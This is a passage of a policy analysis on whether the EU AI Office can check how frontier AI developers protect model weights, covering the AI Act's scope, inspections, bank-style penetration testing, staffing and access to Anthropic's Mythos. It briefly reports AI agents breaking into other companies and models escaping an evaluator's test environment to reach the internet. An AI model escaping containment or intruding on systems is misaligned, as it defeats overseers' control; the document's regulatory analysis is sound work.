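| Tarnwell never releases the model | Tarnwell has no duty under Article 55 | Tarnwell has the duty only if its own use counts as placing the model on the market |

If the duty starts with release and Tarnwell repairs the flaw in December, it has not breached Article 55(1)(d), even though the criminals still have the model. It would breach the Act only if the flaw was still there in February. As a signatory of the Code, Tarnwell would still have to judge whether the model's risks were acceptable, and to do that honestly it would probably have to consider that a criminal group was already running a copy.

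If the duty starts with training, the Commission can fine Tarnwell for its poor security in November. But when the theft happens, nobody knows whether the model will reach the EU market. If coverage depends on the later release, Tarnwell could avoid a fine by cancelling its EU launch. It might also object that a decision in February cannot make its conduct in November illegal. The Commission's best reply would be that Tarnwell had always intended to sell the model in the EU and had notified the Commission of it during training.

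The Commission has a harder case if the model is stolen before its release. The theft is just as dangerous, but if the duty starts with release, the Act does not apply. The criminals might sell access to the model in Europe, but that would not make Tarnwell its provider, because Tarnwell would not have supplied it. Gori compares this with the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether that argument should be enough, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the theft.

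Starting the duty with training does not settle the second version either, because the Commission's guidelines set when a model's lifecycle begins but not whether the Act covers a model that never reaches the market. Coverage would depend on whether engineers in Tarnwell's Dublin office use the model. If they do so through an internal coding assistant, Pistillo's argument puts it on the EU market. If Tarnwell blocks their accounts, the argument probably fails, although the weights are on the same servers in California and the theft is the same. Such a rule would also give American developers a reason to keep their best models from their European staff.

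The Commission has the better case on the first version, at least if the company is preparing to sell the model in the EU. On the second, Tarnwell has the better case under the text of the Act, unless it uses the model in Europe.

### What would settle it

A court could settle the question if the Commission fined a developer over an unreleased model and the developer appealed. Such a case would most likely come from the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews noted raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape testing. OpenAI would have a reason to contest the Act's scope because its internal-only model played a role. But the question would not reach a judge if the companies answered all of the Commission's questions or offered commitments that it accepted. A ruling about agents that broke into other companies would also help decide cases about stolen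 weights, since both would depend on whether the Act covered the model.

It would be faster for the Commission to issue new guidelines on whether a model that a company never sells has a lifecycle under the Act, and on which internal uses count as placing a model on the market. A company could still challenge the Commission's interpretation in court.

Legislators could remove the doubt by amending the definition in Article 3(63) or the exclusion in Article 2(8), and they could draw on two American state laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, and Zhang reports that a law passed in Illinois in July 2026 lists development among the activities it regulates. But both states tie their main disclosure duties to deployment. The EU finished one round of amendments to the AI Act in July 2026, so another could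 take years.

A company that plans to sell its model in the EU has a practical reason to protect it early, whatever the law requires. Its defences must be ready on the day of release, and building a register of weight copies or moving encryption keys into secure hardware takes time. Models that a company never intends to sell in Europe are likely to have the weakest protection, and the AI Office may not know that they exist. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. If the EU required developers to write these reports and send them to the AI Office, the office would at least know which weights to ask about.

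## Whether documents are enough or someone must test the defences

A developer's honest answers to the AI Office can still describe defences that would fail. A hands-on test could expose such weaknesses, but it costs more and creates its own risks. It is also uncertain whether the Act lets the AI Office order one.

### What a file can show

Reviewers can find serious faults just by reading documents. For example, a diagram in a Model Report might show that one administrator can both approve a request for the master encryption key and carry it out. A thief would need to bribe or trick only that person, and the AI Office could object based on the diagram alone. Documents also cover longer periods than tests do. Nine months of access logs can show whether the company consistently removed departing staff's access on time, whereas a test shows only how the defences performed during the weeks it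 ran.

A configuration export, a list of settings that a machine produces about itself, is better evidence of how the machine works now than a policy, which describes what managers want to happen. The AI Office can request both under Article 91, and an export is much harder to get wrong by accident. But exports cover only the machines that someone thought to include. Logs can also be incomplete, because an intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete entries.

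Documents are a poor guide to how people and systems behave under attack. An engineer who gets thirty login prompts in one night may approve the next one to make them stop. An alert that someone is copying a large amount of data may go to a mailbox nobody checks. Two permissions that are harmless separately may together give an attacker access to the model's weights. Companies rarely document such weaknesses, because they don't know about them.

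Audits that rely on samples can also miss weaknesses. Suppose Tarnwell, the invented company, runs its model on 4,000 rented servers, and ten of them release the weights to software that nobody has approved. An auditor who examines 40 servers at random has only about a 10 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten. An intruder can keep trying servers until one works. An automated check of all 4,000 would cost little more than checking the sample, so the AI Office should ask how a company gathered its evidence as well as what the evidence shows.

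Tests have limits too. They can prove that a flaw exists, but testers who fail to get in have shown only that they could not do so in the time they had. The Code's minimum attacker is a team of ten professionals with several months, so hiring three testers for a fortnight does not test a company's defences against that attacker. Testers can make up for some of the missing time by starting with an ordinary employee's laptop and password, on the assumption that a patient attacker would eventually get that far.

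### Evidence for three of the Code's measures

Appendix 4 of the Code, by Samwald and colleagues, calls for a registry of every stored copy of the weights. An inspector can check whether the registry is accurate by picking entries and looking for the copies they describe. She can check whether it is complete by searching the company's storage for very large files and looking for each of them in the registry. Only the storage search can find an unregistered copy, such as one that a researcher made for an experiment and then forgot.

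Her search would still miss encrypted copies, which look like any other data, and copies on machines the company does not control, which she can't search. The Code relies on alerts to catch copying to those machines. To test the alerts, she could copy a harmless file of the same size and format to a personal laptop and time how long the security team takes to call her.

Key storage is easier to verify because the Code calls for companies to keep encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that can sign a statement confirming it generated a particular key and will never release it. The inspector can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate without seeing the key. However, the chip is too slow to decrypt a terabyte of weights, so it normally unlocks a working key that the server's main processor then uses. A tester with an engineer's access should therefore try to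 copy the working key from the server's memory, or get the chip to unlock it for an unapproved program.

Tarnwell's temporary keys worked for a week instead of an hour. Anyone could have found this fault by requesting a key, waiting 61 minutes and trying to use it.

Checks on insiders are the hardest to verify. An inspector can compare personnel records with the list of people who can read the weights to see whether the company did a background check on each person before granting access. This comparison needs only documents, but it is far better evidence than a written policy. The records contain sensitive personal data, and EU law restricts how employers may use criminal records, so the company should replace names with numbers before anyone outside sees them.

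A clean record at hiring is weak evidence of how someone will act three years later, after running into debt or falling out with a manager. The Code therefore also asks for periodic tests of staff integrity. A tester might call the help desk, pretend to be a researcher who has lost her phone and ask for a new login. An employee working with the testers could also try to take out a dummy copy of the weights. The second test measures how well the company's systems would stop a real insider, without anyone having to predict who that might be.

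### How far Article 92 reaches

The AI Office could do some of these checks itself if a court agreed that evaluating a model under Article 92 can include examining the servers behind it. The European Commission deliberately included that interpretation in its implementing regulation. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* had reported that the draft covered hosting infrastructure, and the Commission kept that coverage in the final version.

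Article 92(7) gives the broad reading some further support. In the European Commission's copy, it lets the AI Office hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting access, to learn about "internal safeguards" and "other internal procedures and measures". There would be little reason to mention a company's internal procedures if the article covered only how a model answers questions. But paragraph 7 provides only for a dialogue, and a provider can point out that paragraph 3 still describes access to the model.

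If a court accepts the broad reading, hosting infrastructure would include the servers that run the model, and arguably the storage that holds the weights and the systems that release the keys. It would probably not include the office network, staff email or personnel files, although a thief may well start there. The AI Office would have to judge those parts of the company's security from documents.

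Article 92 also suits announced evaluations better than surprise ones. The request must state its purpose and reasons, and the Commission's decision must specify the means of access and a deadline. An announced evaluation can check whether keys expire on time, but not whether the security team would notice an intruder, because the team will know that evaluators are coming. The Commission would also have to let the provider keep logging what the evaluators do, because logging is one of the defences being tested.

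Article 92 also does not clearly authorise anyone to break in. Evaluators get the access that the provider arranges. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to enter a computer system "without right", so an expert planning to attack Tarnwell's servers would be wise to get written permission from Tarnwell and from the cloud company that owns the servers. Article 92 does not mention a power to deceive staff either, for example by phoning the help desk with a false story.

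### Inspections under Article 75a

The 2026 Omnibus (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database) added Article 75a, which gave the AI Office powers of inspection, though only for certain AI systems. Officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. A judge must approve the inspection first if national law requires it. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compares the member states' draft of these powers with those in competition law, under which Commission officials can search a company's offices unannounced.

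The text does not extend these powers to models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, the AI Office has them when it carries out its tasks under Article 75(1). The European Commission's *Article 75* shows that those tasks concern AI systems, mainly those that a company has built on its own model and those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The powers over models are in a different section of the Act, which the Omnibus did not change. Mondaq also describes inspections and interviews as powers over AI systems.

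A provider could use this contrast in court, arguing that legislators knew how to write a power to enter premises and chose in the same year not to write one for models. The argument has some force, but the Omnibus was mainly about AI systems, so the legislators may never have considered inspections for Article 55.

Article 75a could still help indirectly. Tarnwell sells a coding assistant built on its own model, so the AI Office supervises that product and could inspect the company's Dublin office to investigate the assistant. If officials found a list there showing that 300 people can read the model's weights, they could probably use it as a reason to open an inquiry into Tarnwell's security. Article 75a restricts the use of what they find to "the purpose of this Regulation", and Article 55 is part of the regulation.

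They could not plan the visit around finding it, because they have to tell the company the inspection's subject and purpose. In 2015, the Court of Justice annulled two competition-law inspection decisions against the railway company Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had briefed its inspectors on a separate suspicion before an earlier search. Article 75a also covers only the premises of the company under investigation, and the Frankfurt data centre belongs to Tarnwell's cloud company. The servers in California are outside the Union.

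### How banks test their defences under DORA

The closest EU precedent for compulsory security testing is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 law on the IT security of financial firms that has applied since January 2025. Authorities select firms, mostly large ones, that must undergo a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years. In such a test, skilled attackers imitate the groups most likely to target the firm. The procedure has five main steps:

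1. The firm proposes which of its critical functions to test, and the authority approves the scope.
2. An outside intelligence company studies who would attack the firm and how, and the testers build their scenarios on its report.
3. The testers attack the systems the firm really uses for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test. If the testers get stuck, this team can give them some help, such as a login, so that they do not spend the whole period on one obstacle.
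4. The testers and the firm's defenders each write a report, then go through the attack together.
5. The firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs. The authority confirms in writing that the test followed the rules, and authorities in other member states recognise the confirmation.

The firm chooses and pays the testers, as an AI developer would, but the authority has to approve the scope of the test, so the firm can't quietly leave out its most sensitive computers. The largest banks must always use outside testers, while other firms may use their own staff for two tests out of three. The intelligence report also makes it harder for a firm to assume that its attackers are weak, as a signatory of the Code could when writing its Security Goal.

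Central banks were running similar tests before DORA. Since 2018, those in more than a dozen European countries have used a framework called TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank coordinates. Britain began earlier with its own scheme, CBEST. Individual results are confidential, but badly protected passwords and overly generous access rights recur in the anonymised summaries that the Bank of England publishes. These are basic faults at firms that had been closely supervised for years. DORA's own tests are too recent to judge, and with a three-year interval the first full round may last until 2028.

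The differences between AI developers and banks are reasons to design a test carefully, but weak reasons to avoid one. Developers could object that a bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, whereas nobody can recall stolen weights, and that an accident during a test could stop a training run that has cost millions. But a real thief would not take the same care as a tester, and because the loss would be permanent, it is more important to find the flaws first.

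### Oversight of the cloud companies

DORA also lets financial regulators supervise the technology companies that banks depend on. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reports that three EU regulators named 19 such companies in November 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the regulators started from registers in which financial firms record their IT contracts. According to PwC Legal, they then considered how heavily the sector relies on each provider, how easily firms could replace it and what effect a disruption would have.

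The list of critical ICT providers under DORA includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Several of these companies host frontier models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its customers, and Amazon and Google do the same for Anthropic's. The list also includes data-centre operators, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. But the criteria measure how much an outage would harm banks, so a cloud company that held a highly dangerous model but had no banks as customers would not qualify. CoreWeave, which rents specialised AI computing to OpenAI, is not on the list, and neither are OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral.

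One of the three regulators takes the lead for each provider. It can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises, including the systems, networks and devices that serve financial firms. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, each provider must also appoint a legal entity as the regulators' point of contact and pay annual fees for its supervision. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms stop using a provider that ignores the regulator's recommendations.

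The regulators can also inspect premises outside the EU, but only if they cannot get what they need within it and the site has a direct connection with services to EU financial firms. The provider must consent, and the other country's authorities must have received notice and raised no objection. An inspector could therefore visit an Amazon data centre in the United States that processes payments for a German bank, if Amazon agreed and the US authorities did not object. The same power would not cover a building in Texas that only trains AI models.

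Some of this oversight could protect weights by accident. If a cloud company uses the same login system for staff who manage a bank's records and staff who manage a developer's servers, a weakness that inspectors find in that system threatens both. But DORA was written before the AI Office existed and does not provide for sharing the findings with it.

| | AI models (Article 92) | Certain AI systems (Article 75a) | Critical technology providers (DORA) |
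|---|---|---|---|
| Entering premises | Not provided for | Yes, in the Union | Yes, and outside it with consent |
| Questioning staff on the spot | Not provided for | Yes | Yes |
| Access to machines | Model, weights and hosting infrastructure, under the Commission's rules | The AI system, and data held by the company | Systems that serve financial firms |
| Penalty for refusing | Fine | Fine and daily penalties | Daily penalties for up to six months |

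### What outsiders have found

Reviews commissioned by developers have revealed little to the public about how well the developers protect their model weights. Outsiders have also examined these protections, usually uninvited, and some of their findings are public.

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz examined the publicly accessible systems of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found a database without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and would have let a stranger run commands. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. The researchers deliberately stopped once they had confirmed the problem, so they could not tell whether the database offered a way to reach the model's weights.

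In another case, the journalist Brian Krebs reported in May 2025 that an xAI employee had published a key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that the key opened dozens of private models, including unreleased versions of Grok. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked keys, had warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April. Anyone who found it could have used the models but not copied their weights. Still, xAI took two months to respond to a clear warning, a failure that no policy document would have revealed.

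Wiz also searched GitHub for leaked passwords and keys from 50 leading private AI companies, and in November 2025 it reported confirmed leaks at 65 per cent of those examined. Most of these companies do not train systemic-risk models, and a leaked key may not give access to anything important. More worryingly, almost half of Wiz's warnings either did not reach the company or got no reply.

These checks are biased in the opposite direction from a company's own account, because researchers publish the flaws they find and rarely report that a company was secure. They also cover only what is visible from outside. They show that some developers make elementary mistakes, but they can't show whether the best-defended ones could stop a professional team.

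The incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026, in which its models reached the internet from an evaluator's test environment, are stronger evidence for testing. The people who relied on that environment presumably believed its description, but simply trying to open an outside website from inside it would have shown that the description was wrong.

### The dangers of testing

A tester who can reach the weights can also lose or steal them, so good testers never touch the real ones. The company places a dummy file of the same size beside them, with the same protection, and the testers try to extract it. An attack on live systems can also cause an outage, so the control team must be able to stop a test at once.

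The written results are harder to protect, because a regulator that holds them becomes a target for spies. In December 2020, for example, the European Medicines Agency disclosed that intruders had obtained documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval of their COVID-19 vaccine. Some appeared online a few weeks later.

The European Commission's implementing regulation does little to reduce this risk. Companies must send documents digitally, and may use registered mail or hand delivery only when digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult. A document's sensitivity is not a listed reason for using these alternatives. Documents containing malware legally count as not received, which might include a testers' report with a sample of the attack code attached.

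Secrets could also reach governments through the evaluators. The EU treaties require experts who work for the Commission to keep professional secrets, even after their appointment ends. But the regulation does not require these experts to have a security clearance, and the duty of secrecy would not stop one who already worked for an intelligence service.

Copying Article 75a for models could make the problem worse. Under that article, information that the AI Office obtains with the help of outside experts and auditors goes to the relevant national authorities. This is sensible for a chatbot's instructions to users, but sharing a map of where a leading model's keys are stored would give spies more offices to target.

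Testing may also make companies less candid. If the AI Office can demand every internal red-teaming report, lawyers may advise engineers to test less often or to write vaguely. The Code's requirement of frequent red-teaming limits cuts in testing but does not address vague reports. Supervisors of financial firms reduce the problem by not treating security tests as pass-or-fail. The AI Office could similarly announce that it will not seek fines for flaws that a company finds and repairs promptly.

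### Keeping the results safe

The simplest safeguard is to let the evaluators read on the company's premises. Tarnwell would put the full report on a computer with no network connection in its Dublin office, and the AI Office's experts would read it there and take away only notes that both sides had checked. The Commission can probably arrange this under its current rules, because its decision sets the conditions of access and may provide for "internal access". It already protects its own case files in a similar way, since a company's outside lawyers may have to read the confidential parts at the Commission's offices.

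Inspectors of chemical plants work under comparable limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state cover sensitive equipment and remove unrelated papers during certain inspections, but the state must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' doubts in other ways.

Reading documents only on site could make it harder for the Commission to fine Tarnwell. The Commission must prove its case and give the company the documents it relies on, with confidential parts removed, and notes from a reading room may not be enough for that. It could copy only the few pages that show the infringement, preferably after Tarnwell has fixed the flaw they describe.

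Tarnwell could agree today to a test modelled on those used in the financial sector. The AI Office would approve the targets, and outside testers would spend 12 weeks trying to steal a dummy file. Only five people at Tarnwell would know about the test. The AI Office would get a summary and the right to read the rest in Dublin. If Tarnwell offered this as a commitment during a structured dialogue, the Commission could make it binding. A developer could probably refuse such a test, because neither the Act nor the Code requires it to let a regulator choose what its testers attack.

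## Whether EU bodies have the staff and the access

Even if a developer agreed to a security test like the ones banks undergo, someone at the AI Office would have to judge whether the testers had chosen the right targets. The AI Office has about 125 employees, few of whom work on the most advanced models. In 2026 an EU agency could not test a leading American model until five months after its launch. Critics cite both facts as evidence that the EU cannot do this job yet.

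### How many people, and what they know

The AI Office has grown much less than the Commission planned. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year. That November, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that it wanted 53 more people for its new enforcement work. But in October 2026 The New Indian Express still put the number at around 125. In June, Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The two counts may differ in whom they include, but neither is close to the planned number.

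Two units do most of the work on general-purpose models, and they had 71 staff between them in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. One handles regulation and compliance. The other, the safety unit, examines how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The safety unit had 36 people according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026), and over 40 according to Virkkunen. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that it had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, its head since January 2026, is a long-serving Commission official with a doctorate in neuroscience and a background in telecoms policy.

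Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". That is encouraging, but it could mean experience in testing whether a model can hack or in defending a data centre. The Commission has not published how many staff have defended a data centre.

The AI Office wants more security specialists. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a July call for applications, lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including an AI security specialist with skills such as model weight security, confidential computing, security auditing and security red-teaming. The Commission has not reserved a number of posts for these specialists, and someone whose expertise is in AI-enabled attacks could apply under the same heading.

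The recruitment call is for about 40 posts during 2027, probably the 38 additional staff that AP reported at the end of July. Applications closed on 8 September, and the Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the EU budget. The new staff are therefore unlikely to help with the first round of requests to developers.

### Pay, contracts and outside help

New recruits get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. They must be EU citizens and work in Brussels. The AI Office's 2025 job advertisements listed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay little tax on their salaries. Leading AI companies pay many of their engineers several times as much.

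The six-year limit is a particular problem for security work. A specialist who had spent those years reading how every large developer protects its weights would have to look for another job, and developers would be among the most likely employers. She would still have to keep what she had learned secret, but a former employer can rarely tell whether someone has kept a secret. Farrell wants the Commission to move towards permanent contracts.

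The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory power, had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It can pay its experts twice a normal civil-service salary.

The AI Office can also bring in outsiders. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had become the office's Lead Scientific Adviser, a post first advertised in late 2024. He researches mathematical methods for proving that software and control systems behave as intended, and his new job includes advising on model testing. The Commission has also put out a €9 million tender for outside model evaluations. Such evaluations normally test what a model can do, so the money is unlikely to pay for testing a developer's security by trying to steal its model.

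The number of staff the AI Office needs depends on who does the testing. If developers paid for the tests, as banks do, and three officials each spent half their time for six months supervising a test, six tests a year would take fewer than five full-time staff. Even an office of this size could spare that many, but they would need to know how professional attackers work. If the AI Office ran the tests itself, the 40 new posts would not be enough.

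### How ENISA got access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and limited the preview to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). These organisations were supposed to use it to repair flaws in important software before attackers found them. The UK institute published its tests of Mythos within six days of the announcement, while no EU body had access to it.

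The Commission was talking to OpenAI at the same time, and OpenAI offered access to a new model without being pressed. Anthropic was slower and declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reports that Commission officials had travelled to San Francisco to negotiate, and that the terms were still open at the beginning of June. One open question was how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model, presumably because the model needs access to software to search it for flaws, and Anthropic runs the model.

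In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals on national security grounds. Anthropic disabled a less powerful version of Mythos that it had released more widely. Some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the preview. Constantin reports that the order cut ENISA off. The terms of ENISA's access were still unsettled at the start of June, so it may have lost access it had been promised but not yet received.

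The White House later eased the restrictions, but it remained unclear whether foreign institutions could use Mythos. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The agency did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Neither did the UK institute, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

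ENISA is examining what Mythos 5 can do, such as how well it finds flaws in software. Its testers learn no more about how Anthropic guards the model's weights than a customer would, so this case doesn't test whether the EU can check developers' security. The results could still help the AI Office decide how well the weights should be protected.

Access also depended on the companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic had the same duties under the AI Act, but one offered its models early and the other took months to agree on terms.

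### Whether the AI Act could have compelled it

The Commission could not have used the AI Act to force Anthropic to give it access to Mythos before 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers began. In May, Regnier said that once they did, the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed".

After that date, Article 92 would have allowed the Commission to demand access to Mythos 5 for an evaluation, provided the model was on the EU market. Supplying it to a single European company would probably be enough to put it on that market. The Commission would have a weaker case for demanding access to the April preview, because in early June the British government was the preview's only known recipient outside the United States, and it is disputed whether the Act covers models before release.

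A successful order would still have given the EU less than it wanted. Many European politicians hoped to use Mythos to find and repair flaws in Europe's systems, but the Act does not oblige a developer to supply its model for that. Access under the order would also have gone to the Commission and its experts rather than to ENISA.

The Commission's new powers may have helped even without being used. ENISA's access was confirmed less than six weeks after the powers took effect, and Anthropic may have preferred to settle the matter before receiving a formal demand. But the US government had relaxed its limits in the meantime, which could explain the timing equally well.

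Evidence about weight security should be easier to get than access to a model, because the Commission can demand documents under Article 91 without first justifying an evaluation. Access to the servers that hold the weights is likely to be harder to get. Anthropic and ENISA needed more than three months to agree on the use of a model that Anthropic kept on its own machines, and a login to those servers would be far more sensitive.

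### Whether Washington could block an inspection

An order like the one in June could stop the AI Office from inspecting an American developer's servers. The AI Office hires only EU citizens for its contract posts, so nearly all of those staff would be foreign nationals under such an order, whether they inspected the servers from Brussels or in California. US export rules treat showing controlled technology to most foreign citizens as an export, even inside the United States. Deliberately breaking those rules can lead to prison, whereas a company that breaks the AI Act risks only fines and the loss of the EU market.

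The June order restricted access to models, so an order in the same terms would probably not prevent Anthropic from sending documents to Brussels, such as a list of employees who can read the weights. But the US government could issue a broader order or classify particular defences, and the Code already lets signatories redact Model Reports where national security laws require it.

Articles 91 and 92 contain no exception for a company whose own government forbids it to answer. The Commission could therefore fine a developer that obeyed a US order, but a court might well reduce the fine, since the company could not lawfully have obeyed both the US and the EU. Excluding the model from the EU market would also achieve little, because the US order might already have removed it.

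The US administration also puts pressure on the EU in less direct ways. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the EU's main platform law, from entering the United States. An EU official told AFP in October 2026 that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. The same official admitted the trouble over access to Mythos could happen again.

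This pressure matters because the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. A commissioner deciding whether to fine an American developer for weak encryption would know that the United States could respond with a tariff on European cars. But American officials might object less to a European demand for better security than to a fine for how a platform moderates posts, because the United States also wants to keep spies away from its companies' model weights.

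Politics in Washington may change. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI agreement since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. But the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, still answers to the president.

### Whether EU bodies can keep the secrets

The AI Act's confidentiality rules, in Article 78, bind the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act, and specifically protect source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures", and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Act doesn't define "adequate" here either, so the security standard for the Commission is as vague as the one for developers.

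The duty to delete may also not take effect for years, because the Commission has at least five years to impose a fine and could argue that it needs the file until then. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has an agreement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Members of the public can request documents from the Commission, but it can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation.

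Most people who read Model Reports probably have no security clearance. The Commission's internal rules require staff to be vetted by their own country and hold a clearance before they see information classified as EU CONFIDENTIAL or higher, but a company's report is not classified simply because it is sensitive. The July call's conditions include character references but not a clearance. By comparison, signatories of the Code must run background checks on everyone with access to unreleased weights.

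The Commission could classify the most detailed security documents and clear a few officials to read them. That would reduce the risk from insiders, but vetting can take months, and the AI Office already loses candidates because it hires slowly. The Commission could reasonably clear five or six security specialists and let the rest of the office work from summaries.

Two recent intrusions at the Commission help explain developers' worries. On 30 January 2026 the Commission found traces of an attack on the system that manages its staff's mobile devices. It contained the attack within nine hours, but the attackers may have obtained names and phone numbers. In March intruders took data from the cloud infrastructure that hosts the Commission's public websites, though the Commission said its internal systems were not affected. Neither attack is known to have involved the AI Office's files, but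 a skilled spy would try to avoid detection.

The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2022 that EU institutions' cybersecurity preparation did not match the threats they faced. A regulation adopted in 2023 requires each institution to assess its cybersecurity risks and address them. A joint board supervises this work and can issue warnings and recommend audits, but it cannot impose fines.

A thief who broke into the AI Office would normally find descriptions of developers' defences, but would still have to get past those defences. The danger would be greater during an evaluation, when the Commission's experts might hold working logins to a developer's servers.

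### What critics want, and the Commission's answers

On 18 May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission, saying that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. They included Benifei and Axel Voss, a German conservative. Voss had argued earlier that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 staff. Those units had 71 in August and would have about 111 if the Commission filled every post it advertised and nobody left.

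Benifei also wants the AI Office to have political backing and operational independence. Independence would matter most in a dispute with Washington, because more staff would not protect officials from a decision to drop their case. In November The Future Society and other groups sent an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal of models from the market where necessary. They also want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. The same argument applies to security claims, which outsiders have even fewer ways to check.

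The Commission says the rules are "fully fit for purpose", as Regnier put it in October. He said they were already working because companies had handed over information, but gave no details. His answer, like Virkkunen's to Parliament in May, was mostly about legal powers. On staffing, the Commission points to its current staff and the posts it has advertised.

The Commission's latest questions to developers are somewhat better evidence of its expertise. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents, including how they had changed their security practices afterwards. But noticing that an answer is incomplete takes less expertise than recognising that a complete answer is wrong.

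### What would show that capacity is sufficient

A larger headcount would be weak evidence that the Commission can check security, because 40 new lawyers and policy officers could not judge whether Tarnwell's temporary keys expire on time. The Commission could publish how many of its staff have professional experience of attacking or defending large computer systems, without naming them. If it had ten, it could plausibly supervise tests at all the leading developers. With one or two, it would depend on contractors and might struggle to notice poor work.

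Another measure is how quickly a body gets access. The UK institute had results on Mythos within six days of the model's announcement, while ENISA was still waiting for the model five months later. If the AI Office issued a formal demand for access, the time before its experts could start work would show how useful Article 92 is in practice. The hardest test would be a demand for the newest version of a model while the US government objected.

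The AI Office could show most directly that it has the staff and access it needs by finding a flaw in a developer's protection of its model weights that the company's own reviewers had missed. If the company then fixed the flaw, critics would find it harder to argue that the office can only read what it is sent. The details would have to stay secret, but the Commission could announce that this had happened.

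The Commission could also test its own defences by hiring a professional team to try to steal a dummy Model Report from the AI Office, and tell developers how far the team got. If the team failed, developers that refuse to send sensitive documents to Brussels would have to explain why. If it succeeded, the Commission would know what to repair before a spy found the same way in.
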